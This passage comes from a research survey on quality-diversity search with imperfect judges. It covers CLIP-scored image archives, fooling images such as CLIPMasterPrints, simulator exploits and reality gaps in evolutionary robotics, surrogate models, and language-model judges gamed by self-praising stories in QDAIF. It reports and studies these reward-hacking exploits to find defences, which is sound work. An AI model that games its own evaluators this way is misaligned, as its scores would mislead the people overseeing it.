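where $p(X)$ is how likely the picture is to occur at all. A designer could use a low $p(X)$ to discount a high confidence. Generative models of the time could not handle pictures as complex as ImageNet's, so Nguyen and colleagues could not test this. Later searches have used image generators in a simpler way, by altering the generator's input instead of the pixels, so that everything the search tries should look like a plausible picture.

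### Search guided by CLIP

Many of these searches use CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, as the judge. It turns a picture and a text into vectors and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. Unlike AlexNet, it can score a picture against any description, and it can supply both the score and the diversity measure. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) still uses this setup as a standard benchmark.

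*Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) combined CLIP with StyleGAN, a generator of faces. One search scored each face by how well it matched "Elon Musk with short hair" and sorted faces into 40,000 cells by how well they matched "A person with red hair" and "A man with blue eyes." The paper's best method follows the gradients of CLIP's outputs instead of mutating at random. It achieved a higher QD score than MAP-Elites for all three celebrities tested.

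For Beyoncé, only one of the resulting archives was free of significant visual artefacts. In the other runs, the search had moved far from the generator's usual inputs, and poor pictures that exploited CLIP to score highly had overwritten good ones in the archive. The method still had the highest QD score for that prompt. Fontaine and Nikolaidis are concerned that CLIP may perform differently for celebrities of different ethnic backgrounds.

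In the Elon Musk search, Fontaine and Nikolaidis also found intermediate faces that looked better than those in the final archive but scored lower. They interpret this as overfitting to CLIP. Single-objective search with Adam, a standard gradient method, drifted towards unrealistic faces too. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found the two methods' best pictures comparable, but they had first excluded Adam's unrealistic ones, so the comparison doesn't show which method produces unrealistic faces more often.

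Searching for diversity added its own problem. To cover the grid, the search has to include faces that match "red hair" badly as well as faces that match it well, and *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022), a follow-up study, points out that an unrealistic picture is one way to get a bad match. The search can also satisfy a diversity measure without producing the intended variety. With "A small child." as a stand-in for age, the search for Jennifer Lopez placed an older-looking face on a younger-looking head. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis replaced that measure with "A frowning person", the search found convincing younger faces that it had missed.

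### One picture for many captions

Unlike AlexNet's confidences, CLIP's scores don't have to add up to 100 per cent, so one picture can score highly for many captions. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single pictures that would score well on many captions, by maximising the lowest of a picture's scores:

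$$\max_x \; \min_{c} \; s(x, c),$$

where $s(x,c)$ is CLIP's score for picture $x$ and caption $c$.

CLIP scored ten famous paintings between 0.27 and 0.33 against their own titles. Freiberger and colleagues used gradient descent on the pixels to find one picture that scored about 0.54 with all ten titles. They also evolved the input to an image decoder, without access to CLIP's internals, and obtained a picture that scored around 0.33 with nearly all the titles. In an archive with a cell for each title, the picture that scored 0.54 would win every cell.

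The exploit also worked on captions that the search had not used. A picture evolved for 25 ImageNet classes outscored 97.9 per cent of the real photographs of those classes and 74 per cent of the photographs of the other 975 classes. The newer image-text models BLIP and SigLIP had the same weakness.

Freiberger and colleagues link this to the low scores of real pictures. A perfect match would score 1, but even well-matched pictures and captions usually score about 0.3, because CLIP places pictures and texts in separate regions of its vector space. Unnatural pictures can come closer to the texts than any real picture does. When the researchers moved the two regions closer together, the evolved picture's success rate fell from 97.9 to 1.3 per cent, but a new picture evolved against the altered model still outscored 38.6 per cent of real photographs. Retraining on ImageNet likewise stopped the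 old exploits and weakened new ones without eliminating them.

These were deliberate attacks, so they show that highly portable exploits exist but do not measure how often an ordinary search would find one. They also show that searching through a decoder does not by itself prevent exploits.

### Staying close to the generator's normal outputs

If exploits lie outside the range of ordinary pictures, one remedy is to keep the search within that range. Generators usually start from numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest restricting the search to inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. For 512 values this is about 22.6, and almost all random inputs have roughly that length. But an input with one value at 22.6 and the rest at zero also meets this restriction, even though random sampling would practically never produce it.

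*Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* instead lowered the score of any input that strayed too far from the normal range. It also switched to a better generator, StyleGAN2, and averaged CLIP's score over 32 random cutouts of each picture. The cutouts may help against exploits like those of Freiberger and colleagues, which lost their effect when cropped.

With this set-up, the best gradient-based method filled 18.6 per cent of the cells and had a QD score of 11.5, here averaged over all cells. MAP-Elites filled 4.5 per cent and scored −937, or about −21,000 per elite on a scale where the best possible score is 100. Random mutation had carried the search far outside the normal range. The penalty made this drift visible in the scores but did not prevent it, because MAP-Elites accepts any solution into an empty cell, however low its score.

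Later work applies the same idea to diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) optimised the noise for an aesthetic score and tracked the scores of two other learned judges not used in the optimisation. Without a penalty on the noise, both of those scores fell steadily as the aesthetic score rose. Earlier penalties for unusual noise were only partly effective. A stricter penalty that also covers spatial patterns in the noise gave the best results on all three judges.

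*MIRA* (2025) proves that keeping the input noise close does not guarantee that the resulting pictures stay close, so it proposes constraining the distribution of pictures directly. The two findings are compatible, because a penalty on noise can work well in practice without that guarantee.

Other researchers retrain the generator itself to score higher. *GARDO* (2025) describes the usual safeguard, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

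$$J_\beta = \mathbb{E}[\tilde R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\tilde R$ is the judge's score, $\pi$ the retrained generator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that this mainly slows exploitation down. Generators trained with and without the penalty showed similar faults once they reached the same score, such as recurring styles and missing backgrounds. The choice of judge did not solve the problem either. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training exploited a wide range of image rewards and produced unrealistic pictures full of artefacts.

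*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Optimising only the initial noise for a single reward preserved nearly all the variety and improved two measures of picture quality. But both measures are learned judges, one based on CLIP, and the comparison stopped after 800 training steps.

Such limits have the same drawback for an archive as the earlier penalty on unusual answers, because they also discourage good pictures that the generator rarely produces.

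### Archives of generated pictures

Comparisons with searches that use only the score suggest that an archive can help. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) compared a sample of pictures from its archive with the random pictures that had the highest CLIP scores. For prompts such as "a red boat and a blue car", the archive's pictures were more varied and matched the prompt more often. This judgement is based on a few example grids rather than a count.

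Janmohamed, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models*, ran a larger comparison on 36 prompts. CLIP supplied the score, but a separate model, DreamSim, trained to imitate human judgements of similarity, measured diversity. Their gridless archive favours pictures far from any higher-scoring ones, so a very unusual picture can stay even if its score is poor. At first this preserved failures, such as a live turkey when the prompt asked for a roast one, so the team added a minimum score for entry.

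The table shows results with one generator, SDXL-Turbo. The CLIP score per picture is the total score divided by the average number of pictures. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far a set of pictures is from a set of real ones in quality and variety, and lower is better.

| Search | CLIP score per picture | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janmohamed and colleagues' archive | 0.33 | 0.47 | 81.9 |
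| Quality Diversity through Human Feedback | 0.33 | 0.28 | 122.2 |
| CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that uses only the score | 0.33 | 0.20 | 145.1 |
| Adam, a gradient method that uses only the score | 0.37 | 0.15 | 163.7 |

Both score-only searches added meaningless artefacts that raised the CLIP score, which Janmohamed and colleagues call signs of reward hacking. The images in their own archive were distinct interpretations of the prompt instead. The comparison with CMA-ES is the most informative because its average CLIP score was nearly the same as the archive's, so weaker selection alone doesn't explain the difference. The FID scores are harder to interpret, since a set of good but similar pictures would also score badly.

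An archive alone was not enough, however. CMA-MAE, another quality-diversity method, recorded high diversity partly because its pictures were corrupted or irrelevant, such as dogs instead of a glass of orange juice. Janmohamed and colleagues' own method alters a picture in directions that strongly affect the generator's internal features. When they kept the archive but added random noise at the same stage instead, many of the pictures were heavily corrupted, so the good result depended on how the search created variation as well as on the archive.

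The diversity measure has to be reliable too. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025) tried MAP-Elites with vision-language models, including GPT-4o-mini, judging quality and features such as style and detail. The quality ratings did not match the researchers' own impressions, and the models placed similar pictures in quite different cells. With such a judge, an exploit could spread through the archive with hardly any change to the picture.

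## Simulators and surrogate models as judges in evolutionary robotics

Evolutionary robotics, which evolves the bodies or controllers of robots, has a reliable measure of true quality, such as how far a robot has walked. This is easier to agree on than whether a picture looks like a starfish. But real trials are slow and wear out the hardware, so most searches use a physics simulator as the judge and try only a few candidates on a real robot. Those trials show how far the simulator's scores can be trusted.

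People program simulators, whereas learned judges are trained on data. A simulator's errors come from approximations and bugs, and engineers often know roughly where to expect them, such as when a robot's feet slip on the ground. But a simulator normally repeats the same error each time it evaluates the same controller, so the earlier points about consistent errors also apply to simulators. Surrogate models, which predict the results of resource-intensive evaluations, are learned, and they are the closest parallel in this field to an AI judge.

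### Exploits of physics simulators

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised them. Several of these searches exploited a simulator.

Karl Sims, whose virtual creatures toppled forward instead of walking, also tried to evolve swimmers. His simulator calculated movement in small time steps, using a simple method that worked well at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors when a body part moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors pushed them through the water unrealistically fast.

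Cheney and his collaborators evolved soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which let their lowest cells sink into the ground between time steps. The simulator corrected the overlap with an upward force, which gave the robots free energy to vibrate across the ground.

In 1997, Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Programs with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the force was too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

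Sims's toppling towers resulted from a flaw in what he rewarded, but these three cases resulted from errors in the simulator's physics. Fixing one such error can expose another. When William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists who had supplied the energy model corrected it, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

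These stories don't show how often searches exploit simulators, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising. But researchers still plan for such exploitation. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) names it as the main risk of evolving controllers in simulation, and reports that each component of the simulated robot was checked before use. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) notes that simulated robots can learn shortcuts through space that a real robot could not cross. It also cites evidence that a less detailed simulator can produce better navigation in the real world.

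### Measuring the reality gap

Roboticists call the difference between performance in simulation and on the real device the reality gap. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured it on a four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two parameters. Evolution in simulation selected gaits for the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits averaged 1,294 mm in the simulator but only 411 mm on the real robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some of these gaits transferred much better than others.

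Because only two numbers varied between gaits, the researchers could map the whole range with 5,500 trials in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot. The simulator showed four main groups of high-scoring gaits, while the real robot seemed to have one. Gaits in one corner of the map scored well in simulation and very badly in reality. The simulator was least reliable for gaits that depended on slipping or on staying upright while off balance. Many other gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot, about as far as hand-tuned gaits.

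An archive should do fairly well when errors are concentrated like this. If each cell covered a range of the two numbers, the archive would keep gaits from both the region where the simulator is right and the corner where it is wrong, whereas a single-objective search would keep only the highest-scoring gait. Mouret and colleagues did not test this.

Their own method, the transferability approach, learns where the simulator is reliable. It starts with a few gaits tested both in simulation and on the robot, and measures how closely the two paths match. A model then learns to predict this match from the simulated distance, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. The search looks for gaits that do well on two objectives:

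$$\text{maximise}\quad \bigl(\text{simulated distance}(x),\ \text{predicted match}(x)\bigr).$$

Every 20 generations, the method tests the gait that differs most from the rest of the population on the real robot and uses the result to improve the model. At the end, it returns the gait with the best simulated distance among those whose predicted match is above a chosen level. The whole process uses about ten real trials.

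Ten trials may be enough to learn when a simulator is wrong, even though they are too few to learn how a legged robot moves. For example, many simulators make robots leap unrealistically when they hit the ground, so a rule that treats simulated results as unreliable for any gait with a high centre of mass would exclude a class of exploits.

The resulting gaits went about as far in reality as in simulation, and further in reality than those from any other method tested. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) puts the distances at 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality. That is a loss of 8 per cent, compared with 68 per cent when evolution used the simulator alone. The alternatives did worse:

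- Evolving in simulation and then adjusting the winner in ten steps on the robot improved it, but the result was still much worse.
- Surrogate models that predicted distance directly from the real trials did not significantly improve on evolving the gait on the robot itself, which took 20 trials.

The best possible gait covers about 1,500 mm in reality, so the search missed some of the best real gaits by avoiding those that the simulator models badly.

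This method reduced the gap by using real trials during the search. It kept a single population rather than an archive, and it returned one gait.

### An archive of gaits for a damaged robot

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, combined real trials with an archive. They wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury that nobody had planned for, and gave it a large stock of gaits to choose from. Their method has five steps:

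1. Before the robot goes into use, MAP-Elites tries 40 million gaits on a simulation of the undamaged robot, which takes about two weeks. The score is the distance covered in five seconds. The diversity measure is the share of time that each of the six legs touches the ground, divided into five levels per leg. This gives 15,625 cells, of which about 13,000 end up with a gait.
2. When the real robot's performance drops, it tries the gait with the highest simulated speed and measures its actual speed.
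3. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the difference between the two speeds to correct the predictions for similar gaits.
4. The robot tries the gait with the best corrected prediction, with a small bonus for gaits whose speed is still uncertain.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a gait it has tried reaches at least 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

After one trial, the corrected prediction for gait $x$ is

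$$\mu(x) = s(x) + \frac{k(x, x_1)}{1+\sigma^2}\,\bigl(r_1 - s(x_1)\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the simulated speed, $x_1$ the gait tried, $r_1$ its measured speed and $\sigma^2$ a small allowance for noise. The similarity $k$ is 1 for two gaits that use the legs identically and falls towards 0 as they differ. Suppose the simulator predicts 0.40 m/s for a gait and the damaged robot manages only 0.10. A gait with a similarity of 0.5 and a simulated speed of 0.35 then drops to about 0.20, so the robot will look elsewhere first. Later trials add further corrections of the same kind.

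The table shows the robot's speed with a standard hand-designed gait and its median speed after this process. Each median is from 40 experiments on the physical robot.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
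| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot needed a median of eight trials, which took about a minute. Only two of the 240 experiments reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule. A robot trying gaits in random order would average eight trials to find a suitable one only if about one gait in eight were suitable. The model reduces the number of trials because each trial noticeably changes its predictions for about 10 per cent of the archive.

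Damage recovery is an imperfect test of protection against exploits, because Cully and colleagues built the archive before the damage occurred, so the search could not exploit the simulator errors that the damage introduced. The undamaged robot is a closer parallel, because the only errors were those of the simulator the search had optimised against. The best gaits in the archives reached about 0.40 m/s in simulation, but the real robot ended up with 0.32 m/s after a median of three trials. The gait that the simulator rated highest was almost never good enough on the real robot to end the trials.

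### How much the archive contributed

Cully and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used a simulated robot, with each leg missing in turn, because so many trials would have worn out the real one. The table shows the median speed of the best gait found.

| Method | After 17 trials (m/s) | After 150 trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
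| Random picks from the archive | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian process on the archive, ignoring simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient (step-by-step local improvement) on the archive | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process without an archive | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient without an archive | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The best of a random selection of gaits from the archive reached about 80 per cent of the full method's speed, so the archive accounts for much of the result. But every row includes trials on the damaged robot, and the archive's scores alone would not have identified the gaits that still worked. On the physical robot, even the quickest recoveries from damage typically took three trials.

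The comparison probably overstates how much diversity contributes, because the two methods without an archive also had no information from the simulator and had to search all 36 controller settings from scratch. A fairer test would evolve one fast gait in simulation and give the robot the same number of trials to adjust it. Mouret and colleagues tried something similar on their undamaged four-legged robot, where local adjustment helped but did not close the gap.

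A second experiment used a physical arm with eight joints that had to reach a bin. The arm was tested with 14 kinds of damage, 15 runs for each. With an archive, it got within 5 cm of the bin's centre in every run for 12 kinds of damage. For the other two, it succeeded in 60 and 80 per cent of runs, because the archive didn't contain the positions that would have worked. The same kind of search without an archive reached the bin significantly less often.

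The choice of diversity measure mattered less here than in the reward-tampering gridworlds. In simulation, the hexapod recovered about as well when the experimenters picked six features at random from a list of 63. The hexapod probably needed only a wide range of reasonably good gaits, since the real trials could rule out the bad ones.

### Surrogate models and surrogate-assisted illumination

The hexapod's archive took 40 million simulated evaluations to build. That is impossible when each evaluation is itself a simulation of airflow that takes hours. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2018), in *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, let MAP-Elites search with a surrogate model instead. Their method, SAIL, works as follows:

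1. Evaluate an initial set of designs spread evenly over the possible settings.
2. Train a Gaussian process to predict the score of any design and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Fill an archive with MAP-Elites, using the predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty.
4. Choose elites from across the archive, evaluate them properly and retrain the model on the results.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out, then fill a final archive using predicted scores without the bonus.

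The bonus makes step 3 favour designs that the model may be overrating. This is a good way to choose the next design to test, though it would be a poor way to choose a final one. If the prediction is right, the search has found a good design, and if it is wrong, the test result corrects the model where its error would otherwise have drawn the search.

Gaier and colleagues first applied SAIL to the cross-section of a wing, using 1,000 proper evaluations. They started with 50 designs and tested ten more in each round. In the final archive, 90 per cent of the surrogate model's drag predictions were within 5 per cent of the true values. For the best known designs, the model was about ten times as accurate as one trained on designs spread evenly over the possible settings. MAP-Elites without a surrogate could not match SAIL's designs even with 100,000 evaluations.

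The 5 per cent figure may understate the error in drag, because the score was a logarithm of the drag. If the percentage refers to that scale, an error of 5 per cent at a score of 5 would put the predicted drag off by a factor of about 1.8. In a second task, designing the streamlined shell of a recumbent bicycle, the score was the drag force itself, in newtons, and the model again predicted most designs in the final archive to within 5 per cent.

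In both tasks, the true values came from a flow simulator, and nobody built the designs. The loop therefore protects against errors in the surrogate but not against errors in the simulator that supplies its training data. A surrogate retrained on Feldt's landing simulator would predict that enormous braking forces are harmless.

### A surrogate trained once and one retrained during the search

*Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest comparison of a fixed judge with a retrained one. It describes a search for strong and varied 30-card decks for the card game Hearthstone. A deck's score was the average difference in health between the two players at the end of 200 simulated games. The deck's cell in the archive depended on how long the games lasted and how many cards the player held.

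The surrogate was a neural network that predicted the score and both features. In each round, MAP-Elites ran for a million steps on the network's predictions alone. The method then played 200 games with every elite in the resulting archive, added the results to the training data and retrained the network. It also considered each tested deck for a second archive, which used only game results. The process stopped after 10,000 decks had been tested.

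The table gives averages over five runs. All the figures are for archives based on real game results, so in this case a higher QD score does mean better decks.

| Search | QD score | Cells filled | Best health difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites without a surrogate | 137 | 14% | 15.7 |
| Neural network trained once, on 10,000 random decks | 195 | 22% | 18.7 |
| Linear model, retrained during the search | 276 | 28% | 20.1 |
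| Neural network, retrained during the search | 339 | 32% | 22.3 |

The retrained linear model did better than the neural network trained only once, so retraining made up for the linear model's much lower flexibility. Zhang and colleagues explain that a network trained on random decks has no examples of the kind of deck that MAP-Elites finds by maximising the network's predictions. The search therefore keeps returning decks that the network overrates. Retraining corrects this by adding those decks, with their true scores, to the training data.

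Even the network trained only once was better than no surrogate. Solutions that exploited its errors wasted evaluations, but they could not occupy a cell in the second archive with a false score.

A further experiment shows that the training data mattered more than the timing. The researchers took the network from the end of a complete run and used it, without further training, for a new search. This did better than retraining a network from scratch. A fixed judge can therefore work well if its training data already includes what earlier searches found, although collecting that data took a full run of proper evaluations.

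Retraining worked less well for image classifiers, as networks retrained on fooling pictures of digits were soon fooled again. One likely reason is that those networks only learned to put the known fooling pictures in a separate class, while the card-game network learned an accurate score for every deck tested, good or bad. There are also far more possible pictures than decks.

The predictions remained rough after retraining. Zhang and colleagues filled an archive using a fully trained network, then placed its elites in a new archive according to their results in real games. Only 44 per cent kept a place, and only 3 per cent landed in the predicted cell, although the average distance from it was just 2.45 cells. Each cell holds only one deck, so some of the other 56 per cent must have been good decks that lost their places to better ones, and they were not all exploits. The network's score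 predictions were typically off by about 3.8 on a scale from −30 to 30.

Each round also started with an empty archive for the predictions. Keeping the old archive gave a lower QD score and filled fewer cells. The researchers suggest that separate archives leave different gaps, so together they cover more cells. Starting with an empty archive also prevents a deck from keeping a mistakenly high score from an earlier version of the network.

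The same drift occurs without an archive. *Energy and Quality of Surrogate-Assisted Search Algorithms* (2025) tested single-objective searches with surrogates and compared predicted scores with true ones afterwards. When the surrogate was trained only in advance, its errors grew as the search moved away from the training data. With retraining, the average error was 3 to 7 per cent. But the retrained models explained almost none of the variation in true scores ($R^2$ of 0.11 and −0.07), so a small average error does not guarantee that a surrogate can tell good solutions from slightly better ones.

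### Transfer to real robots since the hexapod

The largest real-world test of quality-diversity archives among these studies is in robotic grasping. *Domain Randomization for Sim2real Transfer of Automatically Generated Grasping Datasets* (2023) reports about 7,000 grasping movements, found by quality-diversity search in simulation and carried out on three robot platforms. The researchers used domain randomisation, which varies the simulation at random and favours solutions that work under many variations. Selecting grasps from the existing archive by this criterion raised the success ratio on a real robot by 36 per cent. Using the criterion to improve the judge during a further quality-diversity search raised the ratio by 91 per cent.

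*Speeding up 6-DoF Grasp Sampling with Quality-Diversity* (2024) used a similar score to estimate the chance that a grasp would work in reality. It repeated each grasp 100 times in simulation with small random shifts in the object's position and angle, then divided the grasp's score by the highest possible score. In tests on a real arm with a bowl, a mug, a bottle of bleach and a power drill, most failures occurred because forces in the simulator did not match real ones. Shifting the object between repeats doesn't correct how the simulator calculates force.

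The more recent *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) uses quality-diversity search to discover skills on a real robot. It trains the robot's controller partly on movements predicted by a learned world model, a kind of surrogate. The controller could exploit errors in that model, but real experience can correct them.

*Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) reports that varied skills learned in simulation transferred to a physical four-legged robot. Its method rewards variety but does not use a standard MAP-Elites archive, so the result is only indirect evidence about archives. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) presents a damage-recovery method that updates each gait's expected performance over repeated use instead of relying on a single trial. The paper also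 describes follow-ups to the hexapod study that vary the size of the archive or choose between several archives made for different situations.

Real trials remain scarce. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses quality-diversity search to find difficult scenes for robots controlled by vision-language models. Its real-world experiment allows 832 simulated attempts per search but only 20 real ones per combination of model and task.

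### Archives with and without real evaluations

Without real evaluations, an archive offers alternatives to the top scorer but no way to choose among them. Real evaluations after the search can identify the good elites, as the hexapod's trials did, if the archive contains any. Real evaluations during the search can also improve the judge, which changes which solutions enter the archive. SAIL and the card-game search both depend on this.

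Combining an archive with real evaluations can help, because the evaluations remove false scores and the archive supplies varied candidates that expose errors in many parts of the search space. But the transferability approach closed most of the reality gap with about ten real trials and no archive. None of these robot experiments compared an archive with a single-objective search that had the same simulator and the same number of real trials. They therefore give good evidence for using real evaluations during the search, but much weaker evidence that adding an archive reduces exploitation further.

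## Language models as judges of writing

A robot's measured walking distance can show that its simulator was wrong, but no such measurement exists for a story. The only direct test is to ask people, which is slow and expensive. Searches over text therefore usually rely on a language model for the scores, and often for the diversity measure too. The judge's errors can then affect both which cell a text is placed in and whether it is kept there.

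### Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) adapted MAP-Elites to writing in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. Their method, QDAIF, uses language models to write the texts, score them and sort them into cells. They tested it on short opinions about eating vegetables and on very short stories about a spy and a politician. The opinions ranged from negative to positive, and the stories from horror to romance or from a tragic ending to a happy one. With one of these diversity measures, the search works as follows:

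1. The researchers write three examples that cover the range of the diversity measure and put them in a prompt. A language model continues the prompt with new texts, which fill the first cells.
2. The algorithm picks an elite at random and puts it in a new prompt as an example. The model writes another text of the same kind.
3. A second language model, the judge, answers yes or no to a question about whether the text is good or on topic.
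4. The judge also chooses between two labels, such as romance and horror. Its probability for one of them determines which of 20 cells the text belongs to.
5. The text competes for its cell as in standard MAP-Elites.

The score comes from the judge's probabilities for the two answers:

$$s = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

A score of 0.995 means that the judge gives yes 199 times the probability of no, and at 0.999 the ratio is 999. The score measures the judge's confidence that a text passes, not how good the text is. A competent story and a brilliant one should both get a yes, but the search keeps whichever scores higher. A text may score higher just by resembling the wording of the question.

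### What human readers thought

Bradley and colleagues compared QDAIF with four simpler methods, running each for 2,000 iterations. Fixed prompting used the same three examples every time, and shuffled prompting changed only their order. Random search added every new text to a growing pool of examples, while quality-only search limited its pool to the 100 highest-scoring texts.

The judge sorted the texts from all five methods, including fixed prompting, into the same cells, and each method's highest-scoring text in each cell represented that method. The methods differed in how they chose the examples for the next text, so the comparison does not show what a user would get by taking only the top text from a quality-only search.

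Of the five runs for each method and topic, the researchers took the one with the median QD score and selected five texts from across its cells. Two of six annotators rated each text from 1 to 5 and labelled its category without knowing which method had produced it. This gave 280 annotations across 28 experiments. The table averages the results over the three topics.

| Method | Readers' average rating | Human QD score |
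|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompting | 4.133 | 0.767 |
| QDAIF | 3.900 | 0.772 |
| Quality-only search | 3.533 | 0.650 |
| Shuffled prompting | 3.500 | 0.696 |
| Random search | 3.300 | 0.606 |

The human QD score is the sum of the average ratings for three categories (the two ends of the range and a neutral middle), divided by the maximum. A method loses points if readers find no text in a category.

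Both searches used the same judge, so QDAIF's advantage over quality-only search is some evidence that an archive protects against exploitation, but the evidence is weak. Each average covers only 15 texts, and the ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, so the difference of 0.37 is no larger than its standard error. One run per topic also gives little information about how much the results vary between runs. The annotators were the paper's authors and selected colleagues, and two people's ratings of the same text differed by 0.9 points on average.

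QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than every alternative on every topic when the judge scored the texts, but it only tied with fixed prompting on the human QD score and had a lower average rating from readers. Much of its advantage over fixed prompting therefore seems to have existed only in the judge's scores, although three categories are too coarse to show all the variety in 20 cells.

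Readers' ratings generally rose with the judge's scores, but not for scores between 0.995 and 1. A correlation tends to weaken in any narrow range, so this alone does not prove that the search was exploiting the judge. Comparing the judge's scores with the readers' ratings of the same texts gives stronger evidence. The averages below are for five texts per search.

| Search | Opinions: judge | Opinions: readers | Horror to romance: judge | Horror to romance: readers |
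|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompting | 0.957 | 5.0 | 0.940 | 3.4 |
| Quality-only search | 0.976 | 3.8 | 0.831 | 2.9 |
| QDAIF | 0.997 | 3.2 | 0.956 | 3.7 |
| QDAIF without starting examples | 0.997 | 1.7 | 0.970 | 1.4 |

For opinions, the readers' ratings fell as the judge's scores rose, much as true quality fell in the reward-model experiments when selection became too strong. QDAIF did worse than quality-only search on this topic. In one of its elites, the writer said three times that they would rather have scrambled eggs than vegetables for breakfast, and the judge gave it 0.998. For stories sorted by genre, however, both the judge and the readers rated QDAIF above fixed prompting and quality-only search. The study thus gives some support to each expectation about archives, depending on the topic.

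### Starting examples and stories that praise themselves

The clearest exploits appeared when Bradley and colleagues started the language model from an instruction alone, without hand-written examples. The human QD score averaged 0.383 across the three topics without the examples and 0.772 with them.

In the genre search, four of the five texts that readers saw described and praised a story about a spy (or a "spook") and a politician instead of telling one. One ended, "The story is well written and has a lot of suspense." The judge gave these four texts scores from 0.977 to 0.998, and both readers gave each of them the lowest rating, 1. As the table shows, the judge scored this set of texts higher on average than the set from the search with starting examples.

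Self-praise works as well for romance as for horror, so the same exploit can be used across genres. The four texts came from cells spread across most of the range, and two of them were almost identical apart from sentence order. They probably spread by copying, because the language model tends to imitate an elite that appears in its prompt as an example. Readers often found no clear genre in these texts, so the judge had also misclassified them as different kinds of story.

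Self-praise in a text is not always a sign of an exploit. With starting examples, the elite at the romance end of the archive contained the self-praise "suspenseful and exciting", but this was followed by a story about a spy and a politician secretly in love, and readers rated the text 4.5.

The opinion pieces had a similar problem. All five texts from the search without starting examples repeated the prompt's introduction, such as "Here is a random opinion piece", and then repeated their own first sentences. A reader would see a copying error, but the judge scored each of them at least 0.993.

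Good starting examples make such texts less likely because the language model imitates what it is shown. They don't prevent exploits entirely, as the scrambled eggs case shows. They can also restrict variety: with fixed prompting, the model sometimes copied whole passages from its examples. Limiting how far an image search can move from a generator's normal outputs can restrict variety too.

The results also depended on how the search varied its texts. The standard method replaced all the examples in the prompt at each step, while an alternative replaced only one and drew on a larger pool of texts. Without starting examples, the alternative achieved a human QD score of 0.540, compared with 0.383 for the standard method. Its texts on the opinions topic, also produced without starting examples, had an average rating of 4.3, the highest of any version of QDAIF on that topic, so good results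 did not always require starting examples.

The study did not collect readers' ratings for quality-only search without starting examples. It therefore shows that an archive can fill with exploits, but not whether quality-only search would have done better from the same start.

The judge's QD score also did not rise with readers' ratings. When Bradley and colleagues used larger language models to write the stories, readers' average ratings rose from 3.43 with 13 billion parameters to 3.60 with 30 billion and 4.03 with 70 billion, but the QD score was lowest for the largest model.

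### Scoring by embeddings

An older way to score text is to compare embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. The designer writes a description of the desired text, and the score is how closely the description's vector matches the text's, as with CLIP. A text that just repeats the description therefore gets the highest possible score.

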